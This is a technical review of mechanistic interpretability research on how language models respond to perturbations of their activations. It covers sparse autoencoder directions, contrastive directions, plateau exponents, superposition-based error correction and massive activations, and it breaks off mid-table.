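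In March 2024, Wes Gurnee used the isotropic baseline to study the errors of sparse autoencoders. He ran GPT-2 small on two million tokens and replaced the residual stream activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but changing only the length had almost no effect, so the difference came from the direction of the error. The gap remained when he changed one token position instead of all of them. Gurnee called the errors pathological, but he also listed a bad baseline among the possible explanations.

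A month later, Jack Lindsey tested the dictionary directions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each direction, he took inputs on which it was active, set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured the average rise in the model's loss. He concluded that the model responds to these directions much more than chance would predict, and called them high-leverage "levers" for changing its output. He considered isotropic noise a weak control and also tried stronger ones, and he described the results as preliminary.

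Dictionary directions and reconstruction errors both seemed unusually influential compared with isotropic noise. It would be strange if both were special, and a weak baseline could explain much of both results, since the directions and errors, unlike the noise, come from real activations.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lindsey also found that setting a direction's strength to zero had a much larger effect than doubling it. The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, but only the first removes something already in the activation. A baseline therefore has to match the candidate directions in how much of the original activation they remove, as well as in length and covariance.

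### Steps that subtract the original activation

In their second experiment on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel avoided the isotropic baseline. They took a real activation after the first layer and moved it towards either the activation of another piece of text or a synthetic activation drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The output changed sooner when the target was real, both along straight lines and when they kept the activation's length constant. The rotation angle at which KL divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, but the histograms of these angles overlapped more than the example curves had suggested.

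They expected this result from superposition. They estimated that two real activations differ in a couple of hundred features, so a step from one towards the other is divided among only those features. A step of the same length towards a synthetic activation would be spread over many more features and change each one less. They also mixed a real target activation with two random ones, and the output was most sensitive when the target was purely real. However, they tested only two of the many directions in which they could have altered the target.

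Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a flaw in the design. The direction from an activation $x_{\text{base}}$ to a target is $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, so a step along it partly erases the starting activation. Let $\mu$ be the average activation, and write $x_{\text{base}} = \mu + u$ and $x_{\text{target}} = \mu + w$, so that the direction is $w - u$. If $u$ and $w$ are equally long and at right angles, half of the step's squared length comes from removing $u$, the difference between the starting activation and the average. A typical dictionary direction does not remove $u$ in this way, so comparing the two is unfair.

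They solved this by using a "mixture", the difference between two activations other than the starting one. If activations are sums of features, a mixture is also a sum of features, some with negative weights, and it has no built-in tendency to cancel the starting activation.

| Baseline | Direction of the step |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, with equal probability |
| Synthetic difference | From the original activation to a synthetic one with matched mean and covariance |
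| Synthetic mixture | From one such synthetic activation to another |
| Real difference | From the original activation to another real one |
| Real mixture | From one real activation to another, neither being the original |

Lee and Heimersheim tested all five kinds of direction in the middle of GPT-2 small, before layer 6, on two million tokens. They took steps of length up to 101, while two real activations are about 82 apart on average. Differences changed the output more than mixtures did, among both the real and the synthetic directions. Synthetic mixtures had clearly more effect than isotropic directions, as the formula predicts if the output is more sensitive along directions in which activations vary more.

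However, real and synthetic mixtures had almost the same effect. This counts against the original explanation, because a mixture of two real activations should concentrate on relatively few features, just as the difference between them does. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in the result and that baseline effects might explain much of the gap.

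The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because Heimersheim and Mendel compared real differences with synthetic differences, and both subtract the same original activation. Something about the real target must also have mattered. One possibility is that a path to another real activation leads onto a second plateau, so the output switches to a different stable prediction around the middle, while a path to a synthetic point has no such plateau at its end. If so, the early change reflects the destination, and a mixture would not show it because its path doesn't lead to a real activation. The two experiments also changed activations at different depths, so the later one isn't an exact repeat. According to a longer online account of Daniel Lee's (2024) work, the gap between differences and mixtures near the start of the network was small when he measured distance in the last layer instead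 of KL divergence.

### Autoencoder errors and directions against a fairer baseline

Most of Gurnee's anomaly disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used mixtures as the baseline. They confirmed that reconstructions change GPT-2's output far more than isotropic steps of the same length, but steps along a mixture had roughly the same effect as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for various kinds of autoencoder. At other layers, the reconstruction's effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and they had no explanation for this variation.

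This makes the errors less mysterious, but they are still harmful. An ideal autoencoder would leave out only what the later layers don't use, so its errors would have less effect than a mixture. The errors in GPT-2 instead do about as much damage as an arbitrary difference between two activations. Later work gives another reason why isotropic noise was a poor model for the errors, which is that they depend closely on the original activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of that activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its norm.

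Lee and Heimersheim then tested individual dictionary directions. They picked directions that were active on other texts but inactive on the one being tested, so that a step along one would add something new rather than amplify what was already there. On average, every group of directions they tested had larger effects than the isotropic baseline. Compared with synthetic mixtures, some groups had larger effects and others smaller, depending on the autoencoder.

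Part of the variation correlated with the autoencoder's sparsity. Directions had larger effects when the autoencoder used fewer of them, on average, to reconstruct an activation. This could mean that sparser dictionaries are closer to the model's own features, but Lee notes that their directions might instead be closer to the principal axes along which activations vary most. The mixture baseline matches the covariance of activations on average, so it can't rule out this second explanation for a dictionary that favours the largest axes.

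In a comparison of autoencoders that used about 30 directions per activation, directions from the purely end-to-end autoencoder had the least effect on the output. This result is more surprising, because end-to-end training rewards reconstructions that preserve the model's predictions, which should produce directions that affect the output more. Ordinary training instead rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, which, as Olmo and colleagues point out, can make an autoencoder neglect features that have small values but a large influence on the output. Ordinary directions also had larger effects than those from an end-to-end variant that also rewards accurate activations in later layers, though this gap shrank with longer steps.

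Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are closer to isotropic, and so have more of their length in dimensions where activations rarely vary. They add that comparing autoencoders with the same number of active directions may be unfair, because an end-to-end autoencoder then preserves more of the model's performance.

The errors of the end-to-end autoencoders also behaved differently from ordinary ones. When Lee and Heimersheim extended each error beyond its normal length, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. End-to-end training penalizes errors that change the output, so it produced errors that have little effect at short lengths. The later rise shows that the output is insensitive to these directions only near the activation.

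All these results are averages over two million tokens, so the average effect at a given length may come from most activations responding a little or from a few crossing a plateau boundary. Lee and Heimersheim looked at some individual curves and found that mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic directions there too, but the difference was less clear than in the averages.

### Targets built from dictionary directions

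A single dictionary direction is a small part of an activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a synthetic activation built from a full set of such directions would affect GPT-2 small as a real one does. They encoded a real activation with an autoencoder, replaced each active direction with another, kept the original strengths, and decoded the result to get a synthetic target. They then moved 1,000 real activations towards targets of each kind and recorded where the last layer's activation changed fastest.

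They chose the replacement directions in three ways. The first was to pick them at random. The second was to pick replacements that were active about as often as the directions they replaced. The third also preserved angles. They first picked a replacement for the strongest direction, then picked the others so that their angles to it were the same as in the original activation.

| Target | Length of the step at the steepest point | Share of the way to the target, in separate runs |
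|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Synthetic, matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |
| Dictionary directions picked at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Dictionary directions matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Dictionary directions matched for frequency and angle | 21.7 | 56% |

Measured in absolute length, the elaborate version is by far the closest to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag" of dictionary directions, and that the relations between its directions matter. The last column weakens this argument. The elaborate targets lie closer to the starting activation than the frequency-matched ones, so a path to them reaches its midpoint after a shorter distance. When every path has the same number of steps from start to target, the three dictionary versions give almost the same result. Giglemiani and colleagues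 write that matching for frequency still helps on this scale, but in their figures the randomly picked directions give the distribution closest to that of real targets of the three.

All three also come closer to real activations than the covariance-matched targets do. Every path in the table subtracts the starting activation, so that subtraction alone doesn't explain the difference. Combinations of dictionary directions therefore seem to capture something about activations beyond their mean and covariance. The 52 per cent share for real targets fits two plateaus meeting halfway, and the 65 per cent share fits a path with a plateau only at its starting point.

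The synthetic activations resembled real ones less when used as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues moved them towards random targets and measured how soon the last layer's activation had shifted by a fixed distance. Real activations had the flattest surroundings. The surroundings of the elaborate synthetic activations were no flatter than those of activations drawn from a normal distribution, and those of the frequency-matched ones were less flat. A point built from dictionary directions can therefore closely resemble a real activation when used as a target, yet lack the plateau that surrounds a real activation.

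### Contrastive directions in larger models

The work on GPT-2 had no positive control. Without a direction that clearly represented something, there was no way to tell how large an effect a real feature should have. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) uses contrastive directions as a positive control. The researchers made directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female by averaging over thirty matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin.

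Averaging over many matched prompt pairs can make a contrastive direction much more concentrated on one concept than the difference between any two activations. Suppose that the activations of two matched prompts differ by 1 along the concept's direction and by 3 in unrelated ways that vary from pair to pair. The difference between the two activations then has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the concept's direction. Averaging over thirty pairs shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.55 and raises the similarity to 0.88. Heimersheim and Mendel had looked for this concentration on one concept in real activation differences.

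The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each model, the researchers took ten prompts from one class, none of them used to compute the direction. They rotated the last token's activation towards the other class and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They applied the rotation at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had autoencoders. Their random directions were differences between the activations of two arbitrary web texts. This is the real mixture baseline from the GPT-2 work, which is much stricter than isotropic noise.

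Contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions. The published curves show this for the English-to-Mandarin concept in all three models and for the other two concepts in Gemma. Autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The main runs used the ten autoencoder directions most active on each prompt, but results were similar for directions picked at random from the dictionary and for those most active on the opposite class.

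The order stayed the same when the researchers repeated the Gemma language experiment without keeping the activation's length fixed as they added the direction, and when they measured the response by cosine distance or KL divergence. The agreement between measures matters because KL curves start flat even without a plateau, as Giglemiani and colleagues saw when they changed activations right before the unembedding. Starting at layer 8 instead of layer 2 weakened the plateaus, but contrastive directions still stood out.

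These results agree with the slopes that Shafran and Geva measured in models of similar size, where contrastive directions had 90 per cent more capacity than random ones. If the response grew in proportion to the step and a plateau ended at a fixed response, a step along a direction with 1.9 times the slope would leave the plateau after 53 per cent of the distance needed along a random direction. Plateaus don't follow such a simple rule, and Shafran and Geva worked at later layers, but contrastive directions had larger effects than random ones in both experiments.

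The baseline still differs from the contrastive directions because it removes little that is specific to English. It uses differences between web texts, which are mostly in English, whereas moving an English activation from the English mean towards the Mandarin mean both adds Mandarin and removes English. Removing English in this way is a milder form of the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim objected to. It could also help explain why the autoencoder directions for Mandarin had little effect, since a step along one of those adds Mandarin without necessarily removing English.

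Later measurements make it unlikely that removal fully explains why feature directions have larger effects. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from ordinary web text in Gemma-2-9B, not selected by class, and moved activations along contrastive directions for wealth and gender. At every angle, these directions had a larger effect than the random baseline for most of the texts. This shows that the advantage also appears from a different starting point, but because the random directions were isotropic, it doesn't show how large the advantage is over a strict baseline.

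The weak response to autoencoder directions also has more than one possible explanation. *Finding features in Transformers* presents it as evidence that autoencoders don't find the features a model computes with. Another possibility is that a dictionary may split one concept among several directions. If a concept's direction is the sum of nine equally long dictionary directions at right angles to one another, each has a cosine similarity of one third with it. A step along just one of them must be three times as long to move the activation equally far along the concept. Each direction could then look almost random in this test even though the model uses their sum. In a different test, which compares pure directions with mixtures of them, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most active autoencoder directions in Gemma differ from controls.

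### Response and use

A reader of the 2026 post asked whether rotating an activation towards Mandarin makes the model write Mandarin. The researchers replied that in Qwen3-1.7B the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80 per cent, at an angle of about 20 degrees. The response in the second-to-last layer peaked at close to the same angle, and the output began to change at about the angle where that response first rose above zero. The researchers added that steering depends on the input and the concept, so this match may not hold in general.

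This is useful evidence because the output changed in the way the direction's label predicts. The earlier GPT-2 experiments measured only the size of the change.

Even a response with the right content shows only that a direction can affect the model's output, and the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network can do that too. Contrastive directions are safer because they are constructed so that the average activation along them differs between the two classes. But the difference between the averages includes everything that separates the classes. At layer 2, English and Mandarin prompts differ in their tokens and script as well as in language, and later layers may rely on any of these.

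The step size matters too. A rotation of 20 degrees moves an activation by 35 per cent of its length. If English and Mandarin activations are normally closer together than that along the chosen direction, the experiment tests values that ordinary text never produces. A more direct test of whether the model uses the direction would replace only an English activation's component along it with a typical Mandarin value, then check which language the model continues in. One could also set the component to its average over both languages and check whether the model still continues in English.

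Of the experiments with dictionary directions, Lindsey's ablations come closest to such a test. He removed an amount that was present in the activation and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Lee and Heimersheim deliberately chose inactive directions, which made the comparison with their baselines cleaner but meant that, judging by the autoencoder's output, the model wasn't using those directions on that text.

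## Whether the flat regions are error correction

The experiments so far measure how a model responds when researchers move its activations, but they don't explain why training would produce plateaus. One theory is that plateaus result from the model correcting errors caused by superposition. If a model computes with features in superposition, interference between them adds noise at every step, and later layers have to remove that noise before it builds up. Those layers would also remove small changes made by a researcher, so the output would be flat around real activations. On this theory, plateaus should end sooner along a feature's direction than along a mixture of features, and their shape would help identify the directions a model computes with.

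### The argument from superposition

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study networks whose features are either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at a time. They count feature $k$ as represented in an activation $h$ if some vector $r_k$ gives a reading close to the feature's true value $f_k$ on every input:

$$|r_k\cdot h - f_k| < \varepsilon$$

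The argument starts from this interference. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. With ten features on, an eleventh feature that is off will typically read about 0.05 away from zero.

The next premise is that computing with noisy readings can make the noise grow. A single neuron can check whether two features are both on by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. Suppose each reading is 0.05 too high, so "on" reads 1.05 and "off" reads 0.05. The neuron then gives 0.10 instead of 0 when only one feature is on, and 1.10 instead of 1 when both are. The error has doubled, and if every layer doubles it again, "off" reads 0.8 after four layers. Hänni and colleagues' networks also add new noise, because they save neurons by having each one respond to a random subset of the features and averaging over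 the neurons that two features share.

To stop the growth, Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with a layer that corrects errors. Its basic ingredient is a rounding function,

$$\text{round}(x) = 3\big(\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13) - \text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)\big)$$

which is 0 for readings up to 1/3 and 1 for readings above 2/3, so 0.10 becomes 0 and 1.10 becomes 1. The network has fewer neurons than features and can't round each feature separately. Instead, it writes each feature onto a random set of neurons with random signs and rounds each neuron's value to a nearby whole number. With these layers in place, a network whose width grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ can carry out a logical circuit on $m$ features over a very large number of steps, failing on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

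The flat parts of the rounding function are plateaus, and a step must be longer to leave them in some directions than in others. In a simplified layer that rounds each feature's reading separately, a step along the direction of a feature that is off crosses the threshold once its length reaches 1/3. A step split evenly between two such features must be 41 per cent longer, because it raises each reading by only 71 per cent of its length. A random step spreads over all the features. With 262,144 features in 4,096 dimensions, it would have to be about 14 times as long as the step along one feature before even the largest reading crossed the threshold. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim conjectured on similar grounds that sensitivity peaks at pure feature directions, so that mixing in even a little of another direction lowers it.

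The second premise is weaker than later papers suggest. Hänni and colleagues prove that error correction is enough to let deep networks compute in superposition. They note that the error could grow exponentially without it, but they don't prove that every network computing in superposition needs it. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, but these relate the amount of superposition to the number of parameters and don't imply that a network needs a correcting layer. The theory also assumes on/off features. Rounding to on or off would destroy the information in a feature that comes in degrees, such as how positive a review is. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only "weak evidence" for error correction.

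### Plateaus without superposition

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory paper, doubted that the GPT-2 experiments tested its theory. In a comment on Heimersheim's post, he argued that two ordinary assumptions would give the same results. The first is that the model behaves correctly and that correct behaviour seldom depends on small variations in the input. For example, putting different sets of five worked examples before an exam question will produce similar but not identical activations, and a model that answers correctly each time can't be very sensitive to the difference. The second is that training gives no reason to expect the same stability around activations unlike any real ones, so synthetic activations needn't have plateaus.

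Chan's other assumption is that the model encodes and reads information along particular directions. A random step is nearly perpendicular to each of these directions, so it barely changes the readings, while a step along one of them changes the reading for that direction a lot. This explains why the model is more sensitive to steps in some directions than others, and the explanation works just as well if the model has fewer features than dimensions.

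Heimersheim agreed that his results couldn't distinguish superposition from its absence. But he thought that "correct behaviour" described what the model achieves without explaining how. The final conversion of activations into probabilities could in principle hide changes in the activations, so he had also tried moving activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second. The difference between real and random activations disappeared, which suggested that the layers in between were responsible. He concluded that some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

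The two positions are compatible. Chan gives a reason why training would favour plateaus, and the later finding that MLP blocks produce them in GPT-2 Large partly answers Heimersheim's question of how they arise. It is still unclear which errors the layers correct. They could be removing interference between features or irrelevant differences between similar prompts, and a plateau around a real activation would look the same in either case.

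### Pure directions and their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for more specific evidence of the theory by comparing candidate features with mixtures of two features. They took two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, made them perpendicular to each other and to the activation, and combined them as $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$. Setting $\varphi$ to 0 degrees gives $d_1$, 90 degrees gives $d_2$, and 45 degrees gives an even mixture. For each $\varphi$, they rotated the activation towards the mixture and recorded the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$, the rotation angle at which the response reaches a threshold.

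They modelled the response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions of length 1 and the weights $w_i$ are their sensitivities. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a certain level, so the exact shape of the function $F$ doesn't matter. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and other features contribute little, the measured points should lie on the curve

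$$x^p + y^p = 1, \qquad x = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}, \quad y = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}$$

With $p=2$, the curve is part of a circle, and every mixture breaks the plateau at the same scaled distance as the pure directions. With a larger $p$, the curve bulges outwards, so mixtures have to go further to break the plateau. As $p$ grows without limit, the curve approaches the corner of a square. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, as in the simplified rounding layer.

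An even mixture has $x = y$, so its distance from the origin is $2^{1/2-1/p}$. The last column below uses this formula to convert the mean exponents for Gemma-2-9B into an extra distance.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
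| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal axes | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |
| Separate thresholds | no upper limit | – | 41% |

The MELBO method searches for directions with large effects on later layers. Each random difference is the mean of 30 differences between the activations of unrelated web texts.

The effect is small. If two contrastive directions each broke the plateau at 40 degrees, an exponent of 2.42 would mean their even mixture broke it at about 43. The typical distance between the measured points and the fitted curve is up to 2 per cent. For autoencoder and MELBO directions, the fitted curve is at most 3 or 4 per cent from a circle, so a single pair is weak evidence and the result depends on averaging over many pairs. The interval for MELBO directions only just excludes an exponent of 2.

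The contrastive result is the most secure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions, 14 for concepts such as wealth, gender and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they stand for. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they used five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also stayed in that range when they started from later layers, added the direction instead of rotating, measured KL divergence, halved or doubled the threshold, or began from Chinese text or code.

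The random controls are less informative than they look, because a mixture of two isotropic random directions is itself an isotropic random direction. On average it must break the plateau at about the same distance, whatever produces the plateau. Much the same applies to the random differences, since averaging 30 unrelated differences gives something close to a draw from a normal distribution, and so does mixing two of these averages. These controls show that the fitting procedure doesn't inflate the exponent, but their exponents would be near 2 in almost any model. The principal axes are a better test because they have structure without being chosen for a concept, and their average exponent is also close to 2.

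Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, and the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The same symmetry explains the final value, but the steady decline suggests that the effect is specific to the contrastive directions and weakens as a direction moves away from them.

### Why autoencoder directions pass this test

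Autoencoder directions mostly looked like random ones in the previous section's response curves, but here their exponent is above 2. These results are compatible because the curves compare how far one has to move along different directions, and calculating the exponent removes that information by dividing each axis by its direction's own plateau-breaking angle.

Suppose two autoencoder directions and a typical random direction all break the plateau at 50 degrees, so the response curves don't distinguish them. If the even mixture of the two autoencoder directions breaks it only at 53 degrees, the exponent for that pair is still about 2.28. A direction can therefore be no more sensitive than average and still be more sensitive than its mixtures with other directions of the same kind.

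The scaling is necessary because directions differ so much in sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions but gave it up because the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence. Without scaling, a pair with very unequal sensitivities would give a stretched ellipse, which wouldn't show whether mixtures are special. Because of the scaling, the exponent can't show how much a direction matters. Two directions with very large effects could have an exponent of 2, lower than that of two directions with tiny effects.

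### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob, another of the theory's authors. Its input is a list of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, two of which are on, plus random noise. The network has to return the list without the noise, using only 1,024 neurons. It computes

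$$y = c_{\text{out}}\, E^\top \tanh^3(c_{\text{in}} E x)$$

where $E$ is a fixed random matrix with entries 0, 1 and −1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted only the two scaling constants. Cubing the tanh function makes each neuron respond very weakly to small inputs, which suppresses noise.

They moved the input along pairs of features that were off. The exponents were between 3 and 3.4, and highest for the network with the most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, the input reached the threshold at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3 along either feature alone, 4.7 along an even mixture of the two, and 5.9 along random directions. Rotating the directions away from the true features again brought the exponent down towards 2, and it was already between 2.3 and 2.6 when their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8.

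That last figure supports the view that the exponents for language models are underestimates. A contrastive direction only approximates whatever feature the model has, and an imperfect approximation lowers the measured exponent. The figure is also relevant to the previous section's suggestion that a dictionary may split one concept among nine directions, each with a cosine similarity of one third to the concept. If language models behave like the small network, directions that far from a feature should have an exponent very close to 2. The autoencoder's 2.28 would then mean that its directions have a cosine similarity above one third to directions the model treats specially.

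The small network shows that the method can detect error correction that someone has built in, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a higher exponent. Unlike in a residual stream, each feature has its own entry in the network's input, so the features are perpendicular where the researchers move them, and superposition occurs only among the neurons. The steps are also large, at about four times the strength of an active feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact exponents for reasons like these.

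### What an exponent above 2 implies

With $p=2$, the sum in the response formula is a quadratic form, like the pullback Fisher metric. A quadratic form has at most one independent axis per dimension of the space, so when there are more features than dimensions, it can't make every feature direction more sensitive than all the directions between them. An exponent above 2 removes this limit. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that their result is evidence for superposition and for what they call feature-specific error correction.

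The step from the exponent to superposition is the weakest part of the case, because a network without superposition can have a high exponent too. Take two features on perpendicular axes, each with a neuron of its own whose output grows as the 1.21th power of its input. The distance the output moves is

$$\sqrt{|x|^{2.42} + |y|^{2.42}}$$

and the points at which it reaches a threshold lie on a curve with an exponent of 2.42. All this takes is a separate nonlinear response for each feature that starts slowly and then speeds up. Chan's two assumptions allow for that. The measurements cover 33 contrastive directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, so they can't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

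If a model has hundreds of thousands of features, an exponent of 2.42 in the formula would give a step along one feature (a pure step) barely more effect than a random step of the same length. Suppose 262,144 equally weighted features point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Any step then overlaps slightly with all of them, and at this exponent the many small overlaps add up to far more than the one large overlap of a pure step. A random step would have to be only about 3 per cent longer than a pure one to have the same effect, compared with about 66 per cent longer if there were 8,192 features. For the theory to work with hundreds of thousands of features, the true exponent would need to be well above the measured one, which is possible given how the measurement errs.

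Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may push small deviations back onto it without using fixed feature directions. This could also produce exponents above 2 if mixtures lead away from the surface. Text is rarely half Arabic and half Haskell, for example, and 19 of the 33 directions stand for natural or programming languages. But wealth and gender often occur together in text, and that pair has an exponent of 2.40, so rare combinations can't be the whole explanation.

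Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent, hoping to find features without labelled prompts. In these preliminary experiments, which they haven't published in detail, they found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They now think that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. The claim that it is necessary is provisional, because it rests on candidate features in language models and true features in one small network.

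### Layers that undo one another

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a more literal kind of correction in many language models, in which adjacent layers systematically write opposing vectors to the residual stream. They summed what each layer's attention and MLP blocks add, then computed the cosine similarity between different layers' totals over about 100,000 tokens. For neighbouring layers the average was about −0.2, and in places it reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote unrelated or slightly similar vectors. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models but not in GPT-2 or Phi, and it developed during training.

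Opposing vectors could result from a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues intervened. They scaled one layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly, and the cosine similarity changed almost linearly with the scaling. This is good evidence that the second layer responds to what the first one added.

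They then used the Jacobian of the second layer to find which parts of the first layer's addition it opposes. If an eigenvalue is −1, the layer completely cancels a small change along that direction, and if it is 0.5, the layer enlarges the change by half. Among the directions most prominent in the first layer's addition, the eigenvalues clustered around these two values. In pairs of layers without the correction, they clustered around zero. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

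Correction between neighbouring layers probably doesn't cause the plateaus. GPT-2 has clear plateaus in both its Small and Large versions, but lacks this correction. The correction is also proportional, cancelling the same share of a change whatever its size, which can lower the slope but can't create a sharp edge. To produce a plateau with a sharp edge, layers must suppress small changes and let large ones through, as the rounding function does.

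Error correction between layers and plateaus could still interact in models that have both. MLP blocks do most of the correcting, and they also produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues that Patrawala and colleagues examined are negative, so a layer tends to shrink a small change in most directions. Over many layers, this could make the region around an activation flatter than the plateau mechanism alone would. Measuring the exponent in GPT-2 or Phi would help separate the two effects, because neighbouring layers correcting each other couldn't produce an exponent above 2 for contrastive directions in those models.

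The correction also makes important directions harder to find, because some of the directions an autoencoder finds at one layer may carry content that the next layer erases. Such a direction can be prominent in the activation and have a clear meaning, yet contribute little to the output beyond what the next layer computes from it before erasing it.

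## Whether shape measured without intervening predicts the effect of intervening

The shape of the cloud of activations is easier to measure than slopes or plateaus, but the two-entry example in the first section showed that it can be misleading in principle. Several groups have tested how misleading it is in real models by measuring a shape and then intervening to check what it seemed to imply.

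### Very large entries

The simplest such measure is size. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of entries in the residual stream are far larger than the others, sometimes by a factor of about 100,000. These entries occur mostly at the first token and have nearly the same value whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from about 69 to 37 per cent. It did no harm to set the same number of ordinary entries to zero, or to set the massive entries to their mean.

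The entries' extreme size therefore predicted the harm from setting them to zero, but not the effect of the other replacement. The later layers evidently needed no information about the prompt from these entries, so the harm from zero is entirely what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Normalisation helps explain why setting a very large entry to zero is so harmful. Suppose a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 10,000. Normalising it divides every entry by roughly 10,000, so the ordinary entries end up close to zero. If the large entry is set to zero, the divisor falls to about 64 and the ordinary entries come out about 156 times larger. The slope at the original vector would not predict this change, because while the large entry is present, a step of length 1 in any direction barely changes the normalised vector.

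Even when the intervention is zeroing, an activation's size does not predict the effect in every model. Owen and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and found that suppressing massive activations does not always make a model collapse.

### The path from token to token

The activations at one layer, taken in the order of the text, form a path with one point per token. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether the bends in this path affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $x_k$ is the activation at position $k$ and $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ is the step to the next one, the bend is the angle

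$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

which is zero if the path runs straight. They averaged the last three angles before each prediction and compared the result with the prediction's entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Their idea was that a model can extrapolate more easily from a straight path.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, paths were straightest in the middle layers, where curvature correlated with entropy at about 0.15, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was weak but consistent, and in Pythia it appeared at the stage of training when the paths began to straighten.

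King and colleagues then moved single activations in the middle layers by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. For each token they tried 300 such moves, drawn from five different parts of the space, and calculated the correlation between the change in curvature and the change in entropy.

| Kind of change | Where it lies | Reliable link to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | Anywhere | No |
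| Random subspace | A randomly chosen plane | No |
| Activation subspace | The two axes along which activations vary most | No |
| Trajectory subspace | The two main axes of this text's own steps | Yes |
| Planar | The plane of the two latest steps | Yes, the strongest |

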